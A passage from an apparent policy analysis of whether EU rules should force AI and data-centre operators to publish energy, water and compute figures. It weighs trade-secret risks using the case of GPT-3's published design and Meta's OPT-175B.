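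Article 5 therefore protects information about how operators run their businesses far more than model designs. The EU could publish water use and cooling data while still withholding data traffic volumes and, where an operator showed a real risk, yearly electricity use. Before publishing a site's water use, officials would have to check that readers couldn't combine it with the site's label to estimate its electricity use.

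Evidence of actual harm would strengthen the companies' case. Google's explanation describes what competitors and attackers could do but gives no example of either doing it. Such examples would be hard to find, since a company that uses a rival's figures has no reason to announce it.

Past disclosures are also a poor guide to how much compute and energy figures would reveal about closed models. Luccioni and colleagues list training energy or emissions for 11 representative models or groups of models, and developers released the weights of all but GPT-3. For an open model, a compute or energy total adds little to what a rival can already learn from the weights.

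GPT-3 is a more informative case because OpenAI kept the weights private but published the model's size, architecture, training data and compute in 2020. Two years later, Meta released OPT-175B, an open model built to match GPT-3's size and performance, which followed many of the settings in OpenAI's paper. The paper clearly helped others build similar models, though that doesn't establish how much business OpenAI lost. Meta's engineers could copy the number and width of the layers from the paper. With only a compute total, they could have estimated how many chips they needed, but they would have had to work out the design themselves.
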